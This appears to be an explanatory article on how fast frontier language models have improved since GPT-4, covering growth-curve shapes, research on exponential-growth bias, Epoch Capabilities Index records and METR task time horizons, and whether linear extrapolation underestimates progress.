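# How fast frontier language models have improved since GPT-4, and whether linear extrapolation underestimates what comes next

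## What does it mean to extrapolate AI progress linearly?

A language model is a computer program that reads text and continues it. It processes text as tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. GPT-4 was the strongest language model when OpenAI released it in March 2023, but several companies have since built stronger ones, so it is no longer a frontier model.

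Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to make a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Inference compute is the computation the finished model uses each time it answers. Researchers mostly test what models can do using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A model that solves 60 out of 100 tasks scores 60%.

Forecasts of next year's models usually start from how much models have improved in recent years. The simplest method is linear extrapolation, which assumes that each future year will bring the same improvement as the average past year. Many writers on AI think this method underestimates future progress. Whether they are right depends on how progress is measured, and much of the disagreement comes from that choice.

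### Four shapes of growth

A quantity y grows linearly if y = a + bt, where a is its starting value and b is the amount added in every unit of time t. It grows exponentially if y = a(1 + g)^t, which means that every unit of time multiplies it by the same factor, 1 + g. Its doubling time is then constant at ln 2 / ln(1 + g), which is 7.3 years for growth of 10% a year and one year for growth of 100% a year.

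Growth can also be faster than exponential, which means the growth rate itself rises and each doubling takes less time than the last. A common example is the hyperbola y = C/(T − t), in which each doubling takes half as long as the one before it and y goes to infinity as t approaches the date T. In an S-shaped curve, the growth rate falls instead. The usual formula, the logistic y = K/(1 + Ae^(−kt)), looks almost exponential while y is small and flattens as y nears the ceiling K.

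In the table all four start at 100 and reach 110 after one year.

| Year | Linear: 100 + 10t | Exponential: 100 × 1.1^t | Hyperbolic: 1,100/(11 − t) | S-shaped: 500/(1 + 4e^(−0.1206t)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 122 | 121 |
| 5 | 150 | 161 | 183 | 157 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 1,100 | 228 |
| 20 | 300 | 673 | none (infinite at year 11) | 368 |

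After two years the four columns lie between 120 and 122, a difference that noise would hide in most measurements. After ten years they range from 200 to 1,100. A short record is therefore weak evidence of which shape growth is following, and even a long one may not be enough. Rypdal (2017) examined a claim that the worldwide record of installed wind and solar capacity already revealed a limit to growth, and showed that the data provide no rational basis for choosing between an exponential and a logistic curve.

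World population growth has at times been close to hyperbolic. Yakovenko (2025) fitted data from 10,000 BCE to 2023 and found that population first grew exponentially, doubling about every 1,440 years, and then faster than exponentially. From about 1700 it followed a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2030. In 1960, von Foerster and colleagues had put that date at 2026. Population will be finite in both years, so a formula can fit centuries of data well and still give impossible results soon after the data end.

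Exponential growth appears as a straight line on a chart with a logarithmic vertical axis, where equal distances stand for equal multiples (1, 10, 100). This is because taking logarithms of y = a(1 + g)^t gives log y = log a + t log(1 + g), which is linear in t. Faster-than-exponential growth bends upwards on such a chart, while linear and S-shaped growth bend downwards.

"Linear" extrapolation has no definite meaning unless the forecaster specifies the scale. Suppose a quantity has gone 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years. Extending a straight line through the last two points gives a forecast three years later of 20 on an ordinary chart and 64 on a logarithmic one. When growth is uneven, the forecast also depends on the period used to fit the line.

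### Three claims that sound alike

People who argue that linear forecasts of technology fall short tend to run three claims together:

- Progress is exponential in some quantity. This is a claim about the shape of a record on a named scale.
- The growth rate has risen. This compares two periods on the same scale, for example a doubling time of twelve months that has shrunk to six.
- People's intuitive guesses are too low. This is a claim about forecasters, and testing it takes a record of what they guessed.

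Any of these can be true without the others. A quantity that doubles every year for twenty years grows exponentially but does not accelerate in the strict sense of a rising growth rate. In everyday speech people would still call it accelerating, since each year adds more than the last. A forecaster who reads a logarithmic chart correctly need not underestimate it.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made all three claims in one early and influential essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), which contrasts an "intuitive linear" view of technology with a "historical exponential" one. His explanation for the intuitive view is partly mathematical, because an exponential is nearly straight over a short enough stretch. People remember the recent pace best, assume it is permanent, and project it over the next ten or a hundred years.

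Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of speed per $1,000 for 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. He expected a straight line on a logarithmic axis, but the line curved upwards. Speed per $1,000 doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote, so the exponential growth rate was itself rising. He attributes this to two feedback loops: engineers use each generation of tools to build the next, and as a technology becomes more cost-effective, people invest more in improving it. Any one method, such as shrinking transistors, eventually reaches its limits, but in his account another then takes over, so the long exponential is in effect a chain of S-curves.

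Kurzweil's argument gets much weaker when he moves from computers to technology as a whole. Unlike speed per dollar, "progress" has no unit, yet he holds that its rate doubles every decade and that the twenty-first century will bring some 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. (A steady doubling every decade gives about 14,800; he also assumes that the doubling itself speeds up.) There is no obvious way to check the 20,000-year figure. *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the charge that he cherry-picked his examples, leaving out the many technologies that broke his law, along with the fair reply that this charge is of little use without naming any of those technologies.

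### How people guess

Kurzweil observed that people are biased towards straight lines, and psychologists had been measuring this bias since the 1970s. In Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria's 1975 study, *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, participants saw five successive yearly values, such as 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148, and guessed the value five years after the last one. Each number is roughly 2.7 times the one before, so the correct answer is 22,026. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), 90% of participants guessed less than half the correct value, and two-thirds guessed less than a tenth.

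*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, by Timmers and Wagenaar, restates a formula for the error that Wagenaar and Sagaria had given two years earlier. If the true yearly multiplier is e^b, people extrapolate as though it were αe^(βb), and an unbiased person has α = β = 1. For most participants, β was about 0.20 with tables of numbers and about 0.04 with graphs. In the series above, b is 1, so a person with α = 1 and β = 0.20 multiplies by 1.22 a year and gets 403. A straight line does about as well. Extending the average yearly rise of the five known values gives 329, and extending the last rise gives 613.

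The size of the bias depends on how the experimenter presents the growth. When Timmers and Wagenaar used falling series, about a quarter of the students extrapolated correctly, probably because the series had already covered most of the distance to the answer. More data made the bias worse in Wagenaar and Timmers's *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, which tested 128 psychology students. Some saw a stretch of growth as three points and others as five or seven, and guesses from seven points were about a third as high as guesses from three. The researchers think people go by the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink as the points get closer together. Someone who follows every model release is perhaps in the position of the seven-point group, though none of these experiments tested anything like that.

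In a more recent replication, *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked 227 students at Swiss universities, none of them in science or mathematics, to imagine an epidemic in a country with 974 infections and guess the number after 30 days. The study took place on 25 and 26 March 2020. One group, chosen at random, read that infections grew by 26% a day. The other read that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. The correct answer was about a million.

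In the group given the growth rate, the median guess was 15,000 and 90% guessed too low. In the group given the doubling time, the median was 256,000 and 67% guessed too low. A strictly linear forecast, which adds 26% of the original 974 every day, gives about 8,600. Most of the students knew about the bias in the sense that they expected their fellow participants to guess too low (83% of one group and 91% of the other). When growth was slower, at 9% a day or a doubling every eight days, the doubling-time group's median guess was 15,000, fairly close to the true value of about 13,000.

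People also seem to perceive past exponential growth as linear. In another experiment from March 2020, reported in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the actual number of coronavirus cases on each of the five preceding days. Their average estimates formed very nearly a straight line, too high on the first three days and too low on the last two. They understated the growth over the period by 45.7%.

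People extrapolate linear trends precisely and with little bias, according to *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs* (Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene, 2022), which tested 521 people on scatterplots. This supports plotting exponential growth on a logarithmic axis, where it becomes a straight line, although a later experiment, *The exponential growth bias in graphs*, found that either a linear or a logarithmic axis can badly mislead readers in the wrong context.

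The extrapolation experiments don't show whether AI will go on growing exponentially, because the experimenters made the growth exponential themselves. Wagenaar and Timmers asked for the future value "provided that the process goes on uninhibited", a condition that isn't guaranteed outside the laboratory. Epidemics, for example, run out of people to infect, so a person who expects growth to tail off may guess well below the exponential and be right. The experiments are still a good reason to distrust an unaided hunch about where a fast-growing quantity will be in five years.

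### Why a percentage is a poor scale

The most familiar measures of AI progress are percentage scores on benchmarks, which are poorly suited to extrapolation. Suppose the best score on a benchmark rises from 40% to 70% in a year. Linear extrapolation gives 100% for the next year and 130% for the year after, which is too high because scores can't exceed 100%. The scale also has a floor. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that a score of zero seldom means a model has no ability, so a doubled score doesn't mean that ability has doubled, and slowing gains near 100% don't mean that progress has stalled.

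Equal gains in a test score may not be equally hard to achieve, because the last ten questions may be far more difficult than the first ten. The shape of the trend also depends on how the scores are expressed. If a model family scores 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% in four successive years, its gains in percentage points are 23, 15 and 7, so progress appears to be slowing. But the odds, meaning the ratio of correct to wrong answers, are roughly 1, 2.7, 7.3 and 19 to one. They multiply by about 2.7 each year, so they grow exponentially, and their logarithm grows roughly linearly.

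Statisticians often prefer the logarithm of the odds for test results, but Lewis objects that this is a convention and that other curves fit benchmark data just as well. In his view, a benchmark can rank models but cannot measure the distances between them. Describing progress as steady requires a scale like Celsius, where every degree is the same size. Describing capability as doubling also requires a true zero, as on the Kelvin scale. Nobody has built either kind of scale for AI capability.

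Benchmarks also saturate. Models come so near the maximum score that the test no longer separates them, and researchers then write a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on the new test are not comparable with scores on the old one, which leaves no long-term line to extend. Researchers have tried to get around this with two measures. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single score per model that the research group Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

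On a linear scale, the ECI has risen in roughly a straight line, while time horizons have curved upwards. Lewis thinks the two charts are essentially the same picture with a different vertical axis, and that neither measures capability itself. A prediction that the ECI will reach a certain score by a certain date can still be checked, whatever the index measures. But if each additional ECI point corresponds to multiplying the time horizon by a constant factor, then a linear forecast of the ECI and an exponential forecast of the time horizon are the same forecast, and the linear one looks more cautious only because of the choice of axis.

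## How fast have overall benchmark scores risen since GPT-4?

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the record rose from 126 points in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to 162 in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. That is an average of about 11 points a year, but the record hardly moved in the first year and has risen by 14 or 15 points a year since late 2024. A line fitted to the early models therefore predicts much slower progress than one fitted to the later models.

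### How the index works

*A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines about 40 benchmarks of different difficulty into one scale to get around saturation. The ECI is the public implementation of this method.

They assume that each model m has a single capability, C_m, much as a chess player has a rating. Each benchmark b has a difficulty, D_b, and a slope, α_b. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

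score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is a logistic curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. If the slope is steep, the benchmark saturates quickly, because a few points of capability take a model from nearly 0% to nearly 100%.

Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 110, a hard one has a difficulty of 150, and both have a slope of 0.15. A model with a capability of 130 scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 5% on the hard one. A model with a capability of 150 scores 99.8% and 50%. The second model is much better, but its score is only about 5 points higher on the easy benchmark, compared with about 45 points higher on the hard one.

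Epoch AI uses a computer to find the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce a table of known scores, in which most models have results for only some of the benchmarks. At one stage, it used 1,123 results from 147 models on 39 benchmarks. Epoch AI can still compare two models that share no benchmark if enough other models have scores on both of their benchmarks, because those scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other.

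The formula doesn't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every capability and difficulty, or if you double them all and halve every slope. Epoch AI therefore sets the scale with two fixed points, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. Ho and colleagues used different units, in which the frontier advanced by about 0.6 a year. They describe that as the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, which is about 12 points on Epoch's scale.

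The next table translates index scores into test results for some leading models, which makes the scores easier to interpret. It uses an earlier edition of Epoch AI's index. OTIS Mock AIME is a practice version of a difficult American school mathematics competition, and FrontierMath is a set of much harder problems.

| Model | Index score | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
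| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 1% | no score listed |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | 7% | 1% |
| o1-mini (September 2024) | 136.8 | 47% | 1% |
| o1 (December 2024) | about 141 | 73% | 9% |
| o3 (April 2025) | 144.3 | 84% | 10% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 149.6 | 91% | 27% |

GPT-4 already scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, so that test could measure little of the improvement in later models. The competition problems distinguished well between 2024 models but were close to saturation by the time of GPT-5.

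### The record from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5

All scores below come from data Epoch AI accessed on 1 September 2026. Each model held the record when it came out, though the table leaves out some smaller increases in the record.

| Model | Release | Index score | 90% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
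| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 | 124.2–130.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
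| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Progress on this scale sped up once, during 2024, and there is no clear sign of a further speed-up since. A year after GPT-4's release, the record score was only 0.3 points above GPT-4's. It rose by 16.2 points in the second year and 15.9 in the third. The pace has been steady since the speed-up, at 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.

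Comparisons should use scores from one edition, because new test results change the estimates for old models. In June 2026 the news site ProPakistani reported Epoch's scores for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro as 161 and 160. Both scores were more than a point higher by September. Gemini 3 Pro was two points ahead of GPT-5.2 in an edition with data up to December 2025, but GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead in the September 2026 edition.

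Some corrections are much larger. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 134.9 points in the earlier edition, the source of the mathematics scores above, and scores 140.6 now. The difference equals about five months of progress at the frontier, so mixing editions could easily create a false acceleration or hide a real one.

### When did the pace change?

Epoch AI looked for a change of pace in the scores of 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. It fitted two connected straight lines to the scores of the 17 models that set a new record, trying 5,000 possible dates for the point where the lines meet. The best fit put that point at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

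Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so the researchers compared them using the AIC and the BIC, standard statistical scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. Two lines scored better on both. When the researchers resampled the seventeen points at random 2,000 times, two lines scored better on the AIC 90% of the time and on the BIC about 80% of the time. That is fairly good evidence for such a short series, although they did not compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve.

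The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date spans seventeen months, from March 2023 to August 2024. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the pace within two to three months, but they were looking for a single clean break in artificial data.

A popular explanation for the change is reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. But OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and a few weeks after the end of the interval. The mismatch may be partly due to the method, which fits two lines that have to meet. If the record jumps, the lines can only follow it by starting to climb before the jump.

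The older analysis also seems to have paired a later score with an earlier date for Gemini 1.5 Pro, one of the seventeen records. It lists the model at 132.3 points in May 2024, but the newer edition lists the May version at 127.2 points and a September version at 132.7. Such a mismatch would make the speed-up appear to begin sooner than it did.

In September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to models with and without reasoning. Record-setting reasoning models improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning. The line for models without reasoning runs from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025. Epoch counts every later model as a reasoning model, so its reasoning line tracks the overall frontier from that point on.

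Progress also appears to have sped up among models without reasoning. In the same data, their highest score rose by about 3 points a year from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then by about 11 points a year from there to GPT-4.5. These rates are rough because the scores are uncertain by several points, but they suggest that reasoning doesn't fully explain the acceleration.

### Which curve predicts best?

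The most thorough test of the speed-up is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), published in April. The researchers fitted eight curves to each of four measures of AI capability and checked which curve best predicted scores it had not yet seen. The four measures were:

- The ECI, with the older model GPT-3.5 added so that the record began in March 2022.
- The logarithm of the 50% time horizon, as measured by the research organisation METR.
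- A mathematics index that the researchers built from several tests, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME. It uses the same kind of logistic curve as the ECI, but gives every question its own difficulty and slope.
- A similar index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

In the list of curves, y is the score, t is the time since the first observation, and the other letters are fitted constants.

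| Curve | Formula | What it implies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single line | y = a + bt | A constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two unconnected lines | Reasoning models may have a different level and a different pace |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace, at a date the data choose |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | A very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | A pace that rises by the same amount each year |
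| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | A rising pace |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | A pace that grows by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite capability at time t₀ |

More flexible curves can always be made to fit past scores, so the researchers judged them on forecasts, using expanding-window cross-validation. They fitted each curve to the early part of the record, up to June 2024 for the ECI, and measured how far its predictions were from all the later scores. Then they added one more observation, refitted the curve and predicted again, repeating this until the record ended. They had decided beforehand to give most weight to errors within six months of the last observation used.

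They repeated the test with four versions of the data. One contained only models that set a new record, and another contained the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two converted the record into daily values, in one case by interpolating between releases, so that more frequent releases wouldn't look like faster progress. The main conclusions were the same each time.

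Fitting separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best predictions across the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. A step up from one straight line to a steeper one therefore described the acceleration better than a curve that keeps bending upwards, but only by a small margin. Several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concludes that the data aren't sufficient to determine a precise growth rate.

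The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because it uses the knowledge that a new kind of model would appear and deserve its own line. In June 2024, nobody outside the AI companies had a reasoning model to plot. The result is good evidence about what happened, but weaker evidence that anyone could have predicted it with this method.

WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its scores best. The test gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't allow outside tools. According to Epoch AI, recent training has not focused on such conditions, which might explain the steady pace. But the WeirdML record includes only about a year of models that predate reasoning models, so a change of pace might be hard to detect.

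If the first explanation is right, it also matters for the other three measures, because they are concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Such subjects suit reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes it more likely to repeat what scored well. Progress may not have sped up as much in work that is harder to check. Reasoning arrived together with heavier use of reinforcement learning and more computation per answer, so the study can't show which of these caused the acceleration.

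### Testing the straight line on past data

A simple way to test linear extrapolation is to draw a line through the scores of two earlier models, extend it to 9 June 2026, and compare the result with the record of 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 set that day. All scores are from the September 2026 edition of the index.

| Line through | Points per year | Forecast for 9 June 2026 | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
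| GPT-4 and GPT-4o | 2.2 | 133.4 | 29.0 too low |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 | 9.9 | 158.3 | 4.2 too low |
| o1-preview and GPT-5 | 15.8 | 163.2 | 0.8 too high |
| o1-mini and GPT-5 | 14.8 | 162.4 | 0.1 too low |

The line through GPT-4 and GPT-4o predicts a rise of less than 5 points after GPT-4o, but the actual rise was almost 34. Measurement error can't explain a gap this large. Even with GPT-4's score at the bottom of its 90% interval and GPT-4o's at the top, the line would have reached only 148.

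This line also extends further ahead, 25 months compared with 10 for the lines that end at GPT-5. But it is too low even after 10 months, giving 130.7 for March 2025, when o1 had already scored 142.7. Starting the line earlier would have helped somewhat. In the edition that includes older models, a line through GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rises by about 7 points a year and reaches 145 in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.

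The test makes the later lines look slightly more accurate than they are, because it falls on the day a new record was set. Records rise in steps, and no model had beaten Claude Fable 5 by 1 September 2026. The line through o1-preview and GPT-5 gives 166.9 for that date, which is 4.4 points too high. That error equals three or four months of progress, but it is still far smaller than the 29-point miss.

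Linear extrapolation on the same scale was badly wrong in one case and nearly right in another, and only the fitting period differed. The early forecast was too low because the pace changed after its last data point. The later forecasts also used straight lines, so linearity did not cause the error.

This doesn't show which period a forecaster should use next time. A forecast based on a short recent period reflects a new pace quickly, but it depends heavily on a few uncertain scores and assumes the new pace will last. A long period is less sensitive to any one score but mixes the old pace with the new, which is why the line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 4 points too low. A forecaster can't use either to predict another change like the one in 2024, and the next change could just as well be a slowdown.

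### What is a point worth?

Lewis's objection that benchmarks rank models without measuring the distances between them also applies to the index, because its points have no natural unit. A formula could stretch part of the scale without changing the ranking. For instance, if capability were measured as e^(ECI/10), a steady gain of 14 points a year would become fourfold growth every year.

The logistic curve does give the points a meaning of a kind. Rearranging the formula gives

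ln(odds of a correct answer) = α_b × (C_m − D_b),

so each extra point should multiply a model's odds on a given benchmark by the same factor, e^(α_b). With a slope of 0.15, 14 extra points multiply the odds by about eight. A straight line on the ECI is therefore already an exponential forecast of the odds.

Real scores follow this rule only roughly. On OTIS Mock AIME, the odds of a correct answer rose about twelvefold over the 6.8 index points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-mini. At that rate, they should have risen about sevenfold over the 5.4 points between o3 and GPT-5, but they less than doubled. This is some reason not to treat every index point as equal, though the index averages over dozens of benchmarks, and scores close to 100% are a poor guide.

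Giving each model only one number can also hide differences between models. In the edition with these mathematics scores, Grok 3 and one setting of Claude Sonnet 4.5 have the same index score, 138.07, but on OTIS Mock AIME, Grok 3 scored 56% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 36%. When models have different strengths, their place on the index depends partly on which tests it includes.

The choice of tests can greatly change how much a new model appears to improve on its predecessor. On another composite score, Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first place in September 2026, 6 points ahead of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. On version 4.1.1 of the same index, as quoted in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, the two models were only 0.3 points apart and Astra came fourth.

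The objection is weaker against the claim that progress sped up in 2024. Suppose true capability is a smooth, increasing function g of the index score C. The pace of true capability is then g′(C) times the pace on the index. The frontier has the same score just before and just after a sudden break in pace, so g′(C) cancels when the two rates are compared. If the pace on the index rose by a factor of 1.85 at the break, it rose by the same factor on every such scale.

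This argument works only for a sudden change. A gradual acceleration could disappear completely on a different scale, and Epoch's tests did not rule one out. The argument also can't show that progress was as fast in 2026 as in 2025, because the frontier was at different levels in those years and the scale may be stretched differently at each level.

Comparisons in time avoid the problem. GPT-4.5, the best of the models without reasoning, overtook o1-mini five and a half months after o1-mini's release, and that gap would be the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order. Forecasts of the index score itself can still be checked. Epoch AI extends its trend line for reasoning models to predict that a new record set in mid-November 2026 would score about 168, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174.

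Several strong models have appeared since Epoch drew that line. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 69.9% on the coding benchmark FrontierSWE v2, up from 56.3% for Fable 5.1, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI followed with GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). A gain of 13.6 percentage points on one test can't be converted directly into index points, but once these models have results on enough benchmarks, their index scores will show whether the frontier is still on the line.

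## How fast is the length of tasks that models can complete growing?

In March 2023, GPT-4 could complete about half of the software tasks that take a skilled person 4 minutes. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could complete about half of those that take about 12 hours. The length of tasks that models can complete about half the time doubled roughly every 7 months between 2019 and 2025, and since 2024 it has doubled every 3 to 4 months. Plotted in minutes, task length curves steeply upwards, so a straight line through the early models falls far below the later ones.

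### How METR measures a time horizon

The figures come from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, describe the method, which starts with a collection of tasks whose difficulty varies enormously. They used 170 tasks from three suites:

- SWAA has 66 single steps of software work that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds.
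- HCAST supplied 97 tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, from 1 minute to 30 hours.
- RE-Bench has 7 machine-learning research problems, all rated at 8 hours.

Picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person about 3 seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a financial testing program run thirty times faster takes 8 hours. A program scores every task.

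The researchers then timed professionals with about five years of experience, who made more than 800 attempts totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, a kind of average that gives less weight to one very slow attempt. The researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks themselves because they had no successful timings.

Next, each model tried each task about eight times, with software around it that let it run commands and see the results. The researchers counted every run as a success or a failure, using a threshold based on human performance where a task had a continuous score. Finally, they fitted a logistic curve to each model's results:

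p(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t)).

Here σ is the logistic function, t is how long the task takes humans, and h and β are constants fitted to the model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the predicted success rate is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same formula, but bases task difficulty on the models' own scores instead of human working time. Setting p to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is h/4^(1/β).

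GPT-5, for example, had a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes on the original tasks, according to the LessWrong user tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points imply that β is ln 4/ln(137/25), or about 0.81. The curve then predicts that GPT-5 will succeed at 86% of 15-minute tasks and 26% of 8-hour tasks, with its odds of success falling by a little over 40% each time task length doubles.

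A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that on tasks of between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long the model works, and models usually finish several times faster. Solving a thousand one-hour problems in a row wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

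### The record since GPT-4

METR revised its estimates in January 2026 with Time Horizon 1.1, a second version of the measurement with 228 tasks. On 3 March it corrected a mistake in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps the fitted curves from taking extreme shapes. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026).

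The table separates values from before and after the correction. Most of the post-correction values are rounded figures from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon before the correction (interval) | 50% horizon after the correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
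| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes (1.6–6.9) | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | – | 40 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes (32–106) | – |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes (74–201) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes (117–480) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes (170–729) | – |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | – | about 6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | about 12 hours (5.3–66) |

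Two newer results are harder to compare with earlier ones. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, and *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives its result as roughly 16 hours. On the day it added the model, METR also put a notice on the chart that its tasks can't reliably measure anything above 16 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That result comes from a newer set of tasks, which METR introduced in November.

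Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon and found a doubling time of 207 days for models released from 2019 to early 2025, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. An exponential fitted those data much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve, partly because there was no sign of a slowdown and partly because small differences in early data would produce very different ceilings. But the comparison ended in March 2025, before much of the fastest growth. Epoch AI later tested eight curves on data that included newer models, and the results favoured a switch from one line to a steeper one.

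Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the doubling time than in any single model's horizon. If METR happened to choose tasks that are unusually easy for models, its estimates of every model's horizon would be too long, but the ratios between them might still be about right.

### Why the doubling time depends on dates and tasks

Estimates of the doubling time range from about 3 months to about 7. In the rows below for the revised tasks, the doubling time is 1.5 times as long when measured from 2019 onwards as when measured from 2023 onwards. Task length grows nearly fourfold a year on the first estimate and sevenfold on the second.

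| Models covered | Tasks | Doubling time (95% interval) | Growth per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 to early 2025 | Original | 207 days (166–240) | 3.4 times |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Original | 196 days (162–223) | 3.6 times |
| 2019 to late 2025 | Revised, with old values for the earliest models | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to late 2025 | Original | 165 days (129–211) | 4.6 times |
| 2023 to late 2025 | Revised, January 2026 | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9 times |
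| 2024 to late 2025 | Original | 109 days | 10 times |
| 2024 to late 2025 | Revised, January 2026 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | Longer tasks added | about 3.6 months (110 days) | 10 times |

Much of the effect of the start date comes from the slow growth between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and GPT-4o had one of only about 5 minutes on the revised tasks in May 2024. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 6.5 times in 986 days, or once every 151 days. From GPT-4o to the same model, it doubled 6 times in 560 days, or once every 93 days. A trend line that starts in 2024 shows faster growth than one that starts in 2023 because it leaves out most of the slow period.

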